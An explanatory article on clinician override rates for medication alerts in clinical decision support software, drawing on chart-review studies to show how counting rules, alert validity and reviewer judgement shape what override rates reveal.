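# What override rates do and do not reveal about the accuracy of deployed models

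## Alerts, overrides and how overrides are counted

An override is a user's decision to proceed against a computer's warning or to depart from its recommendation. Doctors do this daily when they order a drug despite a warning from their prescribing software, as do loan officers, judges and child-welfare staff when they set aside a model's score. Because the software logs each decision, an organisation can easily compute an override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that its staff override. A system that staff override nine times in ten is not necessarily wrong nine times in ten. Much of the evidence on how override rates relate to accuracy comes from medication ordering, where researchers have been comparing overrides with patients' records for more than twenty years.

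### From order to override

Doctors in many hospitals prescribe through an order-entry program linked to clinical decision support, software that compares each order with stored medical knowledge and facts about the patient. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in a Seoul emergency department. The doctor selects a patient, confirms the diagnosis, searches for a medicine and enters the dose, route and duration. The program checks these entries against a database of rules that the hospital buys from a vendor. If an entry breaks a rule, an alert (a warning or recommendation about that case) appears before the doctor confirms the order.

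Suppose the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful and a toxic dose, and the doctor adds verapamil, which can raise the level of digoxin in the blood. A rule for this pair triggers an alert. Alerts of this type describe the interaction and the harm it might cause, and often recommend monitoring, a new dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. The doctor can follow the advice by dropping verapamil or lowering a dose, or can override the alert and send the order as written. In many systems, a doctor who overrides an alert first picks a reason from a list.

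Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care and found that the most common reason doctors gave was a promise, "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). Another 16.9% of overrides carried "will adjust dose as recommended". Doctors chose "other" for 19.7%, and typed an explanation for only 3.6%. In the digoxin case, a doctor who picks "will monitor" and then orders a blood test has done part of what the alert recommended, but the log shows an override, with the same entry as if the doctor had forgotten to monitor.

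Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked how doctors responded to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, and what they did afterward. The alert fired 1,243 times during a one-year trial. Doctors had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or override it with a reason, and they overrode 59.6% of the firings and deferred 14.6%. Accepting only moved the suggested orders into a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed 33% of the orders in the basket to start an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, and 12% of those to change the dose of one. Yet doctors who saw the alert signed orders in line with its advice more often than a comparison group who did not see it (49.9% against 34.6%). Some doctors seem to have dismissed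 the alert and then taken its advice elsewhere in the record.

### Kinds of alert

The kidney-disease alert was interruptive, a term Khan and Schnipper (2026) use in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* for pop-ups that require the user to act or at least acknowledge them. The Seoul alerts are passive. A line of text appears in the order form, and the doctor can carry on without responding. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* treats visibility and interruption as separate design choices, and describes a coloured alert at the side of the screen that anaesthetists can easily see but need not answer.

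This difference affects how overrides are counted, because an interruptive alert leaves a click in the log, while a passive one leaves only the order. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of the same Seoul department, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) had to infer overrides using different tests for different types of alert. They counted a dose alert as overridden if the doctor left the dose-related entries unchanged, and an interaction alert if the doctor ordered both drugs. For age, allergy and most other types, they counted an override if the order went through unadjusted. Their algorithm was 95% accurate against cases that two clinicians had reviewed by hand. It counted 63.77% of 102,887 alerts as overridden, which includes alerts that doctors read and disagreed with, along with any they never noticed.

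Alerts also differ in what triggers them. A fixed rule warns if, for example, a patient has had drug A within a set number of days of drug B. Such rules misfire in predictable ways. In a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* traces the false alerts to a time window that was too wide and to rules that ignored patients' measurements, such as heart-rhythm readings. The number of alerts also depends heavily on which vendor's rules a hospital uses. Jung and colleagues report that when the Seoul hospital changed vendors, alerts on one injectable form of sodium bicarbonate rose from 2 in 3,886 orders to 3,728 in 6,482.

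A statistical model instead learns from past cases to turn a patient's measurements into a risk score, and an alert fires when the score crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold makes the same model produce more alerts. The model in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, built for children in intensive care, also has settings for how often the software recalculates the score and how long it stays silent after an alert, even if the score remains high.

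### What makes an alert right

An alert is valid if it is correct and relevant for the particular patient. Otherwise, it is a false alarm. A rule can work exactly as written and still produce a false alarm. A clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed described patients whose records list an opioid allergy because the drug once made them itch, a common side effect. Every new opioid order then sets off the allergy warning.

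In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 orders contain a real problem, and a system raises an alert on 28 of the 100.

| | Real problem | No real problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| No alert | 3 | 69 | 72 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are valid, here 7 of 28, or 25%. Sensitivity is the share of real problems for which the system raises an alert, here 7 of 10, or 70%. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines the inappropriate alert rate as the share of alerts that are false (21 of 28, or 75%), and the false alarm rate as the share of harmless cases that set off an alert (21 of 90, or 23%). Users can override only the 28 alerts in the first row. The three missed problems raised no alerts, so estimating sensitivity requires data from outside the override log.

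Filling in such a table for a real hospital is slow, and some cells are impossible to fill. If the doctor in the digoxin case drops verapamil, nobody learns what the combination would have done to that patient. If the doctor proceeds and the patient stays well, the alert may still have been valid, since a dangerous combination does not harm everyone who takes it. Harm may also appear weeks later, in another clinic's records. Usually an expert has to read the patient's chart to judge an alert, and there are too many alerts for that. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, rejected manual review as unfeasible because 112 primary-care clinicians had received more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts in three and a half years. Evidence on patients' outcomes is even scarcer. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed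 (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found that only five of 44 studies reported clinical outcomes.

The override rate needs none of this work. It is available the same day, for every alert, at no extra cost, and both researchers and hospitals rely on it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported override rates and three reported how many of the overrides were appropriate. When Khan and Schnipper asked an information-systems staff member what makes an alert successful, the answer was partly about use. The staff member said that an alert clinicians accept even 20% of the time is a really good one.

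### Counting rules

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of alerts shown. Calculating it requires a stated rule for what counts as one alert, what counts as an override, and when to check whether an alert was overridden.

An override rate depends on the unit being counted. In two Saudi hospitals, 862,829 inpatient medication orders set off 2,794,296 alerts, more than three per order, and prescribers overrode 93.6% of them, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. An order with five alerts counts five times in that figure. It would count only once if the hospitals had measured the share of orders that went ahead despite at least one alert. Other studies count by visit. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* divides the number of visits in which staff completed the prompted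 action by the number in which the alert fired. If a nurse dismisses a reminder four times and acts on it the fifth time, that visit has a completion rate of 100% by this method, but an override rate of 80% if each firing is counted.

Giving each clinician equal weight, rather than each alert, changes whose behaviour most affects the override rate. Cho, Slight and colleagues studied 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the other 544 had an average override rate of 70%. Those forty people therefore account for nearly half of the weight in a rate calculated per alert, but only 7% if each prescriber counts equally.

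Repeat alerts raise a similar problem, because one judgement can be counted many times. A doctor who has decided that a patient tolerates a drug will probably override each repeat of the alert. For the typical clinician in the study by Ancker and colleagues, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year. When a doctor adjusted a dose several times and drew an alert each time, Jung and colleagues kept only the last attempt. Researchers who work with risk scores must also decide how to count repeats, since a score can stay above its threshold for hours. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* divides each stay into eight-hour blocks and counts at most one alarm in each.

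Researchers also have to decide how to count users who neither accept nor refuse an alert. Under Ray and colleagues' definition, overrides can include non-response as well as dismissal, which suits passive alerts but does not separate disagreement from inattention. Deferrals could also be counted either way. If the 182 deferrals in the kidney-disease trial had counted as overrides, the override rate that Samal and colleagues reported would have been 74.3% instead of 59.6%.

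Timing can affect the override count more than any of these factors. A doctor may cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the same order again an hour later. The alert is logged as accepted, but the patient still gets the drug. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed charts and counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, which raised the overrides in their sample of 382 alerts from 200 to 355. (They had drawn roughly half the sample from alerts logged as overridden, so 200 in 382 was not the hospital's ordinary rate.) The opposite error occurs when a doctor overrides an alert but changes the order later, after a test result or a talk with the patient. *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay* deals with this by checking the status of pharmacists' alerts the next day. Of 103 alerts, 50 counted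 as overridden, 46 did not, and seven were indeterminate. The analyst must still choose whether to include the indeterminate cases in the denominator, which gives a rate of 49%, or exclude them, which gives 52%.

### Ten alerts, three rates

A constructed example shows how much these choices can change the result. Ten alerts fire on a ward in one day. The first four are the same warning, which reappears each time a doctor edits a painkiller order, and the doctor proceeds every time. The fifth concerns an antibiotic dose. The doctor overrides it, giving the reason "will monitor", but four hours later lowers the dose as advised. After the next three alerts, doctors cancel the three orders, but that evening they re-enter them from a pre-built list that the alert software does not check. After the last two, doctors change the orders as advised and leave them changed.

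| Alerts | Every firing, judged by the first response | Repeats merged, judged by the first response | Repeats merged, judged by the order in force after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: painkiller, same warning | 4 overrides of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 5: antibiotic, changed later | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 6–8: cancelled, then re-entered | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9–10: changed as advised | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
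| Override rate | 5 of 10 = 50% | 2 of 7 = 29% | 4 of 7 = 57% |

All three calculations are correct and describe the same ward on the same day, yet the highest rate is about twice the lowest. None of the calculations requires knowing whether any of the warnings was valid.

### The reported range and two readings of it

Published rates reflect this variety of rules as well as real differences between hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. Some of this spread is unsurprising, because the studies include intensive care units and outpatient clinics, and alerts about allergies, doses, kidney function and cheaper substitutes. Rates also vary widely within one type of alert. For drug-interaction alerts, O'Sullivan and colleagues report rates from 55.4%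 to 95.7%, with a pooled estimate of 79.8%.

People tend to blame a rate near the top of this range on either bad alerts or careless users. Clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed at a Boston hospital blamed the alerts. They complained of constant false positives and said that sepsis warnings in particular were rarely accurate or new to them. Yoo and colleagues, on the other hand, note that overriding by doctors is widely considered the main reason these systems prevent less harm from medicines than they could. A member of one of the Boston hospital's alert approval committees also described colleagues who favour more pop-ups because they do not trust clinicians to do the right thing. Both explanations can be true, since clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may stop reading the relevant ones, an effect known as alert fatigue. A rate of 90% is compatible with bad alerts, careless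 users or both.

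## The difference between a valid alert and an appropriate override

Telling bad alerts from careless users requires asking separately whether the alert was valid and whether the user responded to it appropriately. An override rate merges these two questions. In 2012, Allison McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a framework in which reviewers answer both questions about every alert, which sorts the alerts into four groups.

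| | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alert | Successful alert | User non-adherence |
| False alarm | Justifiable override | Unintended adverse consequence |

If a doctor stops verapamil after a valid warning that it interacts with digoxin, the alert is successful. If the doctor keeps prescribing it without monitoring the patient, that is non-adherence. A doctor who dismisses an opioid-allergy warning for a patient who once itched after taking an opioid has made a justifiable override. If the doctor obeys that warning and leaves the patient in pain, the result is an unintended adverse consequence, because the patient would have been better off without the alert. The log records this last case as an acceptance, so it lowers the override rate.

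### Cases that are hard to place

The table's columns describe the quality of the user's response, not which button the user pressed. A doctor who overrides the digoxin warning and then orders the blood test has handled a valid alert well, so a reviewer would count the alert as successful even though the log records an override. "Justifiable override" covers only overrides of false alarms, so it is narrower than "appropriate override", which also includes overrides that are the right response to a valid alert.

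Other cases could go in either row. A patient's kidney function may dip below a drug's safety threshold and recover two days later. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* counts these overrides as appropriate, and they made up most of the appropriate overrides in that study. Vanderbilt's reviewers could instead cite a passing dip as a reason the alert itself was wrong. They could do the same when the medical team had written in the chart that it knew the risk to the kidneys and thought the drug worth it. Another reviewer might say that such an alert was valid and the team was right to override it. The patient's treatment is the same either way, but the system gets a worse score if the alert is judged wrong.

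A patient may need a medication change even when the alert is a false alarm. Reviewers at Vanderbilt judged 96 alerts to be false alarms, yet thought the prescriber should have modified the dose or its timing in 22 of those cases and stopped the drug in 13. Agreeing that a drug needs changing is therefore a poor test of whether the alert about it was valid.

The framework also does not measure how much attention the doctor paid to the alert. Overriding a false alarm counts as justifiable whether the doctor dismissed it unread or studied the chart first.

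### Vanderbilt: overridden first, followed later

McCoy and colleagues tested the framework on alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The hospital's software monitored creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to clear it. The software displayed a warning if a patient's creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dl and the patient was on a drug that can damage the kidneys or that leaves the body through them. The prescriber could modify the order, discontinue it, mark the dose as correct or defer the decision.

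HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report on the published paper, gives the results for 487 alerts. Prescribers initially overrode 400 of them (82%), but modified or stopped the drug within 24 hours in 228 cases (47% of all alerts). At most 87 of these changes followed alerts that prescribers had not overridden, so at least 141 followed overrides. Reviewers found 391 alerts valid (80%) and 82 responses inappropriate (17%).

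*Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (McCoy, 2010), a doctoral dissertation on the same 487 alerts, also reports that only eight of the 82 inappropriate responses followed a false alarm. This figure is enough to complete the table.

| | Right response | Wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alert | 317 | 74 | 391 |
| False alarm | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Total | 405 | 82 | 487 |

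Prescribers overrode 82% of these alerts, but the reviewers judged four in five to be right, so the override rate would have been a poor estimate of the error rate. Most of the overrides were also not refusals. McCoy explains that prescribers often dismissed an alert when it first appeared, then changed the order after talking to their team or a pharmacist. In an earlier study of the same alert system, summarised in the dissertation, prescribers typically deferred an interruptive alert four times before giving a definite answer, and in one case 56 times. After an initial deferral, they modified or discontinued 59% of the orders.

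That earlier study also found that prescribers changed or stopped the most toxic drugs in 61 of every 100 episodes of rising creatinine once the alerts were in place, compared with 40 before. The hospital may have changed in other ways between the two periods, so the alerts may not account for all of the increase. Still, there was a large improvement even though prescribers habitually deferred the alerts.

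The 82% figure depends on what counts as an override. McCoy's dissertation reports that prescribers initially deferred 67% of the alerts. The published figure may be higher because it also counts "correct dose" as an override.

### How reviewers judge an alert

All these verdicts come from adjudication, in which experts read patients' charts and judge each alert and response against written criteria. The Vanderbilt team first ran several pilot rounds of 10 to 15 cases to find where reviewers disagreed, and wrote instructions for those situations. After excluding dialysis patients, it randomly selected 300 hospital stays from a year of stays with at least one of these alerts. The team counted only the first alert for each patient and drug, so a warning that reappeared many times received one verdict.

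Two nephrologists (kidney specialists) each read 200 of the 300 cases, with 100 in common to measure how often they agreed. A web page showed them each patient's orders, laboratory results and alerts together. For every alert, they recorded whether it should have appeared, whether it needed a response within 48 hours, what they would have expected the prescriber to do, and whether the actual response was acceptable. A computer program used the order history to work out what the prescriber had done and when. When the two nephrologists disagreed, a third helped them reach a consensus.

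Other teams follow much the same steps but define a valid alert differently, and that difference can matter more than who the reviewers are. Reviewers at Vanderbilt were instructed to approve an alert if acting on it would have been acceptable. In the Seoul study, Park and colleagues required that an alert both suit the patient's condition and have helped the doctor write the order. The second requirement makes an alert's validity depend partly on what the doctor did with it.

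In the two Saudi hospitals, pharmacists approved an alert if it had appeared in line with its own rule, which is a weaker test than validity. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that, of 307 overridden alerts, the pharmacists judged 246 (80%) to be correctly displayed and 244 (79%) to be correctly overridden. Those two counts add up to 183 more than 307, so the pharmacists must have judged at least 183 alerts (60%) to be both.

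Sampling also limits which of the four groups a study can examine. The Saudi pharmacists reviewed only overridden alerts, so they could not have found a patient who was harmed because a doctor obeyed a false alarm. They chose the sample size after a pilot in which 59% of overrides were appropriate. With 307 alerts, they could expect to estimate a share of that size to within about six percentage points. But they took similar numbers of each common type of alert, even though warnings about duplicate drugs made up almost 80% of all alerts. The 79% therefore describes their sample better than it describes the hospitals.

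### Seoul: what the log missed

Park and colleagues reviewed alerts that doctors had followed as well as alerts they had overridden, so their data can test how much an override reveals about validity. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set the criteria and judged 382 alerts from the emergency department. They found 28 alerts valid (7.3%) and 353 of the doctors' responses appropriate (92.4%).

| | Right response | Wrong response | Undecidable | Total |
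|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| False alarm | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 353 | 23 | 6 | 382 |

The share of appropriate responses can be high simply because most alerts are wrong. The doctors' 92.4% was almost guaranteed because so few of the alerts were valid. A doctor who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about the 354 false alarms, which is one more appropriate response than the doctors gave. But that doctor would also have overridden the 13 valid alerts that the doctors followed.

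The log recorded 200 of the alerts as overridden and 182 as accepted, with 14 valid alerts in each group. An alert's logged status was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it was valid. This result changed when the reviewers counted re-entered orders as overrides.

| | Valid | False alarm | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden, by the log | 14 | 186 | 7.0% |
| Accepted, by the log | 14 | 168 | 7.7% |
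| Overridden, after chart review | 15 | 340 | 4.2% |
| Not overridden, after chart review | 13 | 14 | 48.1% |

After the correction, alerts that doctors had not overridden were about eleven times as likely to be valid as those they had. This is because a net 155 alerts moved from accepted to overridden, and only one of them was valid. The log had grouped the few alerts that doctors took seriously with many false alarms that they had appeared to obey and then worked around. The doctors' final decisions did carry information about validity, but the first entry in the log did not record those decisions.

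The 48% is less reliable than the rest of the table because it is based on 27 alerts, including the six where reviewers could not decide whether the response was right. Without those six, 13 of 21 alerts (62%) were valid. Reviewers who can see that a doctor permanently changed an order may also be more likely to call the alert valid, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

Park and colleagues' count of overrides also leaves out doctors who override a valid alert and monitor the patient. They reached a total of 355 by adding the 340 right responses to false alarms to the 15 wrong responses to valid alerts, which assumes that the right response to a valid alert is always to follow it. This assumption matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the researchers had excluded drug-interaction alerts, for which doctors often promise to monitor the patient.

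### Why 92.9% is not the hospital's override rate

Those 355 overrides make up 92.9% of the sample, which Park and colleagues report as the study's override rate. This figure does not represent the rate for the hospital, or even for the emergency department. During the study period, 728 medications set off alerts in the department, and the researchers picked 20 kinds of alert that they expected to be the least relevant because doctors often overrode them. These accounted for roughly 17,300 of the department's 39,286 alerts. For each kind, the researchers drew ten cases logged as overridden and up to ten logged as accepted. Sodium bicarbonate injection therefore contributed 20 cases from 2,125 alerts, while the antibiotic cefazolin contributed 16 from 275.

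Choosing often-overridden alerts raises the override rate, but sampling nearly equal numbers of overridden and accepted cases probably lowers it, because an earlier study of the department found that doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts. That study used only the log. If doctors re-entered 85% of the orders they seemed to have given up, as they did in the reviewed sample, the 61.9% would rise to about 94%. But the 85% comes from 20 alerts chosen because doctors often overrode them, and doctors may have treated the rest differently. The hospital also changed its supplier of alert rules between the two studies.

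The share of valid alerts has the same limitation. In the 20 alerts that the researchers expected to be least relevant, 7.3% were valid, and the share across the whole department could well be higher. Even so, 7.3% is far below the 80% that reviewers found valid at Vanderbilt, although both studies report that users overrode more than 80% of alerts. Different definitions of an override and of validity explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

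### When reviewers disagree

Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as a kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They subtract the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divide by the largest difference possible. The two nephrologists at Vanderbilt agreed on the validity of 84.6% of alerts, but because both called most alerts valid, they would have agreed on about 71.5% by chance. The kappa is therefore (84.6 − 71.5) / (100 − 71.5), or 0.46. They agreed on whether responses were right 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37.

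The kappas from Seoul are similar, at 0.47 for validity and 0.28 for responses. Agreement was higher in the Saudi pharmacists' pilot, at 0.62 for display and 0.71 for overrides. Poly and colleagues' systematic review gives higher values still, from 0.79 to 0.97 for the appropriateness of overrides, but only 11 of its 23 studies reported a kappa.

One reason for the difference is that many reviewers in the systematic review had an easier task. They judged only overrides, usually against detailed criteria for each type of alert, and often had the doctor's stated reason. The criteria could list "will monitor as recommended" as an acceptable reason, which the reviewers then checked against the chart. In Seoul, reviewers had to guess doctors' reasons because the system did not ask for them. The Vanderbilt nephrologists had no accepted standard for dosing these drugs while kidney function is changing,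 and McCoy reports that some were more willing than others to wait for another creatinine result before worrying. A high kappa shows only that reviewers applied their criteria in the same way, so the criteria could still be poor.

Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the cases fall into one category. If Seoul's reviewers called about as many alerts valid as were finally judged valid, a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to agreement on roughly 93% of alerts. They would then have disagreed on about 27 alerts, nearly as many as the 28 finally judged valid. Other reviewers could easily have found 15 or 45 valid alerts but are very unlikely to have found 200, so the finding that most of these alerts were false alarms is safe. Comparisons that depend on a handful of valid alerts are much less reliable.

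### Hindsight, missing facts and borrowed criteria

Even if reviewers agreed more often, hindsight could still affect their verdicts, because they know what happened after the alert and the doctor did not. Under the Vanderbilt instructions, reviewers had to judge each alert as of the moment it first appeared, but they could use creatinine results from the surrounding 48 hours to identify temporary changes and laboratory errors. Temporary changes were a reason for 31 of the 96 false-alarm verdicts. If all 31 alerts had counted as valid because the danger looked real at the time, the share of valid alerts would have risen from 80% to 87%.

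Hindsight is less of a problem when reviewers ask separately whether the patient really had a kidney injury and whether the prescriber acted well. Later results help to answer the first question, but reviewers should judge the prescriber's decision on what the prescriber could have known at the time. A single verdict on whether "the override was justified" makes it easy for reviewers to use the later results for both.

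Charts also leave things out. At Vanderbilt, the records of orders and laboratory values were usually complete, but reviewers could not always find out why a patient was taking a drug or how well the patient had tolerated it before. McCoy writes that they had to make assumptions, which often led to disagreement. Missing information can bias the review in either direction, because a doctor who had a good reason but didn't write it down looks careless, and reviewers who give doctors the benefit of the doubt will excuse some who had no reason. Asking doctors to explain each override does not reliably supply the missing information. In the Saudi hospitals, about two-thirds of the 13,461 typed explanations were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

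McCoy suggests reviewing alerts as they happen, when reviewers can still collect the prescriber's reasoning, but warns that prescribers may respond faster and better when they know someone is watching. The judgments also depend on the reviewers' specialty, since a nephrologist may consider every kidney alert important, including those a surgeon would find irrelevant. The Vanderbilt nephrologists judged that all 391 valid alerts needed a response within 48 hours, and reviewers from other specialties might well have been less strict.

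Judging alerts against the literature can be circular. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed mostly took their criteria from published guidelines and earlier research, which the people who write alert rules also read. If a guideline exaggerates a danger, the alert rule and the reviewer's criteria will contain the same error, and the alert will look valid. The Saudi test of display is the extreme case, since it compared each alert with its own rule. But reviewers who use the literature can still reject most alerts. Seoul's reviewers also consulted published research when they set their criteria, and they rejected 93% of the alerts because they compared each one with the patient's weight, laboratory results and condition. Such checks can expose a rule that fires for the wrong patients, but finding a guideline that is wrong for everyone requires data on whether patients came to harm,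 which few studies report.

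## What chart reviews of overridden medication alerts found

*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) studied an American academic health centre where prescribers overrode 87.3% of the most severe drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers considered one of those 193 overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* studied a Belgian hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of alerts about very severe interactions, and pharmacists let 96.8% of the overrides they reviewed stand. Other chart reviews found proportions of appropriate overrides between these extremes, and a system's override rate is a poor guide to how many of its overrides are appropriate.

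Weingart and colleagues found that primary-care doctors in late 2000 overrode 91.2% of allergy alerts and 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* attributes those rates to too low a threshold for alerting. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers found 63.5% of the overrides appropriate. In 2002, Hsieh and colleagues studied a hospital where prescribers overrode 80% of allergy alerts. They looked for adverse drug events (harm to a patient caused by a medicine) after the overrides.

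### Three similar rates in the same clinics

Slight, Nanji and colleagues give the clearest comparison between types of alert in *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics*. They counted 157,483 alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary-care practices that were affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals and all used the same software. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts overall, but 77.4% of allergy alerts, 78.0% of alerts about kidney function and 79.0% of alerts about drugs that are risky at the patient's age.

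Poly and colleagues reported that when reviewers compared a sample of 600 overrides with patients' charts, they approved 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts, 39% for age and 12% for kidney function. The average across all types of alert was 53%, at least 14 percentage points from the result for any of these three. A manager who saw only the three override rates would think these types of alert were about equally good.

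Allergy alerts are often wrong because they depend on lists that contain old and inaccurate entries. In the Boston clinics, the most common reason for overriding one was that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction (53.9%). *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examines 48 allergy alerts that intensive-care staff dismissed as inaccurate. Reviewers agreed with 40 of the overrides, in 30 cases because the patient had tolerated the drug before. Other alerts came from faulty matches. One patient's recorded allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, triggered a warning about potassium chloride because both products contained salt water. Someone had entered another patient's reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the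 patients' stay, so the rest could trigger the same alerts again. More recent work, such as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, uses evidence of past tolerance to find false alerts.

Past tolerance is a much weaker reason to override an alert about kidney function, because a drug that was safe when the patient's kidneys worked well can build up in the body as they fail. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers looked for six months of reasonably stable kidney function before they accepted this reason. Physicians usually gave the reason "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past", and reviewers approved only 32% of those overrides. Overall, the reviewers approved 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%). They approved about 36% of overrides for renewed prescriptions but only 5% for new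 ones, where the patient usually had no history with the drug.

That 29.4% is more than twice the 12% that the broader review found for kidney alerts in the same clinics. The broader review's 600 cases covered every type of alert, so its figure is probably based on fewer kidney alerts. The 289 cases came only from prescribers who had received more than 20 such alerts. Both results suggest that most of the overrides were mistakes, but neither is precise.

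A prescriber's override rate was also a poor guide to whether reviewers would approve the overrides. The 25 most frequent overriders in the kidney study overrode 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the other prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts. Reviewers approved similar shares of the two groups' decisions, 28.4% for the frequent overriders and 31.6% for the others. Metformin, a diabetes drug, was an exception. Reviewers approved 54% of metformin overrides by physicians who overrode less often, but only 21% by physicians who overrode most.

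### Promises to monitor

In the same clinics, reviewers' judgments of overridden interaction alerts depend on whether they consider what the prescriber did next. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers eight randomly chosen overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. The clinics had already cut their interaction rules to about 5,000 to reduce false alarms, and the study included only alerts about interactions likely to cause serious injury.

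A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug combinations. They rejected 158 overrides, mainly because the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, an abnormal heart rhythm or serotonin syndrome (a toxic excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves). They judged the other 338 (68.2%) appropriate.

A pharmacist then read the charts to see whether prescribers had done what they said they would. The study set a deadline for each test. For example, a doctor who overrode an alert about digoxin and verapamil with "will monitor as recommended" had two weeks to order a digoxin level. Prescribers had promised monitoring in 121 of the overrides that passed the screening, but ordered the tests on time in only 43 (35.5%). They adjusted the dose in 21 of the 35 cases where they had said they would. Across all types of reason, they carried out the intended action in 214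 of the 338 overrides.

If an override is appropriate only when the prescriber follows through with monitoring, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68.2% to 43.1% (214 of 496). The 68.2% figure reflects the decision at the time of prescribing, when monitoring would have been a reasonable plan, while the 43.1% figure reflects the care patients received. The sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so others may have done better, although the kidney study found little difference between heavy and lighter overriders.

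Poly and colleagues list a very different figure, 12%, for interaction alerts in the broader review of these clinics. This figure may be a copying error, because their table also gives 12% for kidney alerts, and two reviews of the same clinics in the same years are unlikely to differ so much.

### Wards and intensive care

Reviewers at a 793-bed teaching hospital ranked the alert types in much the same order. Over three years, prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Of the overrides they checked, reviewers approved 98% for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts and 62% for interaction alerts. They approved only 26.4% for age alerts and 2.2% for kidney-function alerts, which lowered the average for all types to about 60%.

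This ranking changed when Brigham and Women's Hospital, one of the two Boston teaching hospitals, replaced its home-grown records system with a commercial one in May 2015. Its staff had tailored the old alerts for years, and the hospital lost that work in the switch. Alerts in intensive care increased about fivefold.

Intensive-care staff overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts under the old system and 97.1% under the new one. The share of overrides that reviewers approved rose from 27% to 87.5%, probably because the new system produced many more false alarms, not because staff had become better judges of kidney function. About half of the kidney overrides that reviewers checked in the new system (154 of 303) concerned electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, for which the old system had no alerts. Another common trigger was a kidney injury that was already improving.

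The same problem was more extreme in the hospital's other wards. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a review of kidney alerts there from 2017 to 2018. The system produced 37,100 alerts to change a dose and 5,095 to avoid a drug, and prescribers overrode every one. Reviewers found that 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the avoidance alerts should have appeared. They approved 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the avoidance overrides. As in Seoul, most overrides were appropriate mainly because the alerts should not have appeared. The researchers thought the old alerts had worked better because they calculated the patient's kidney function, adjusted the dose automatically and offered alternative drugs.

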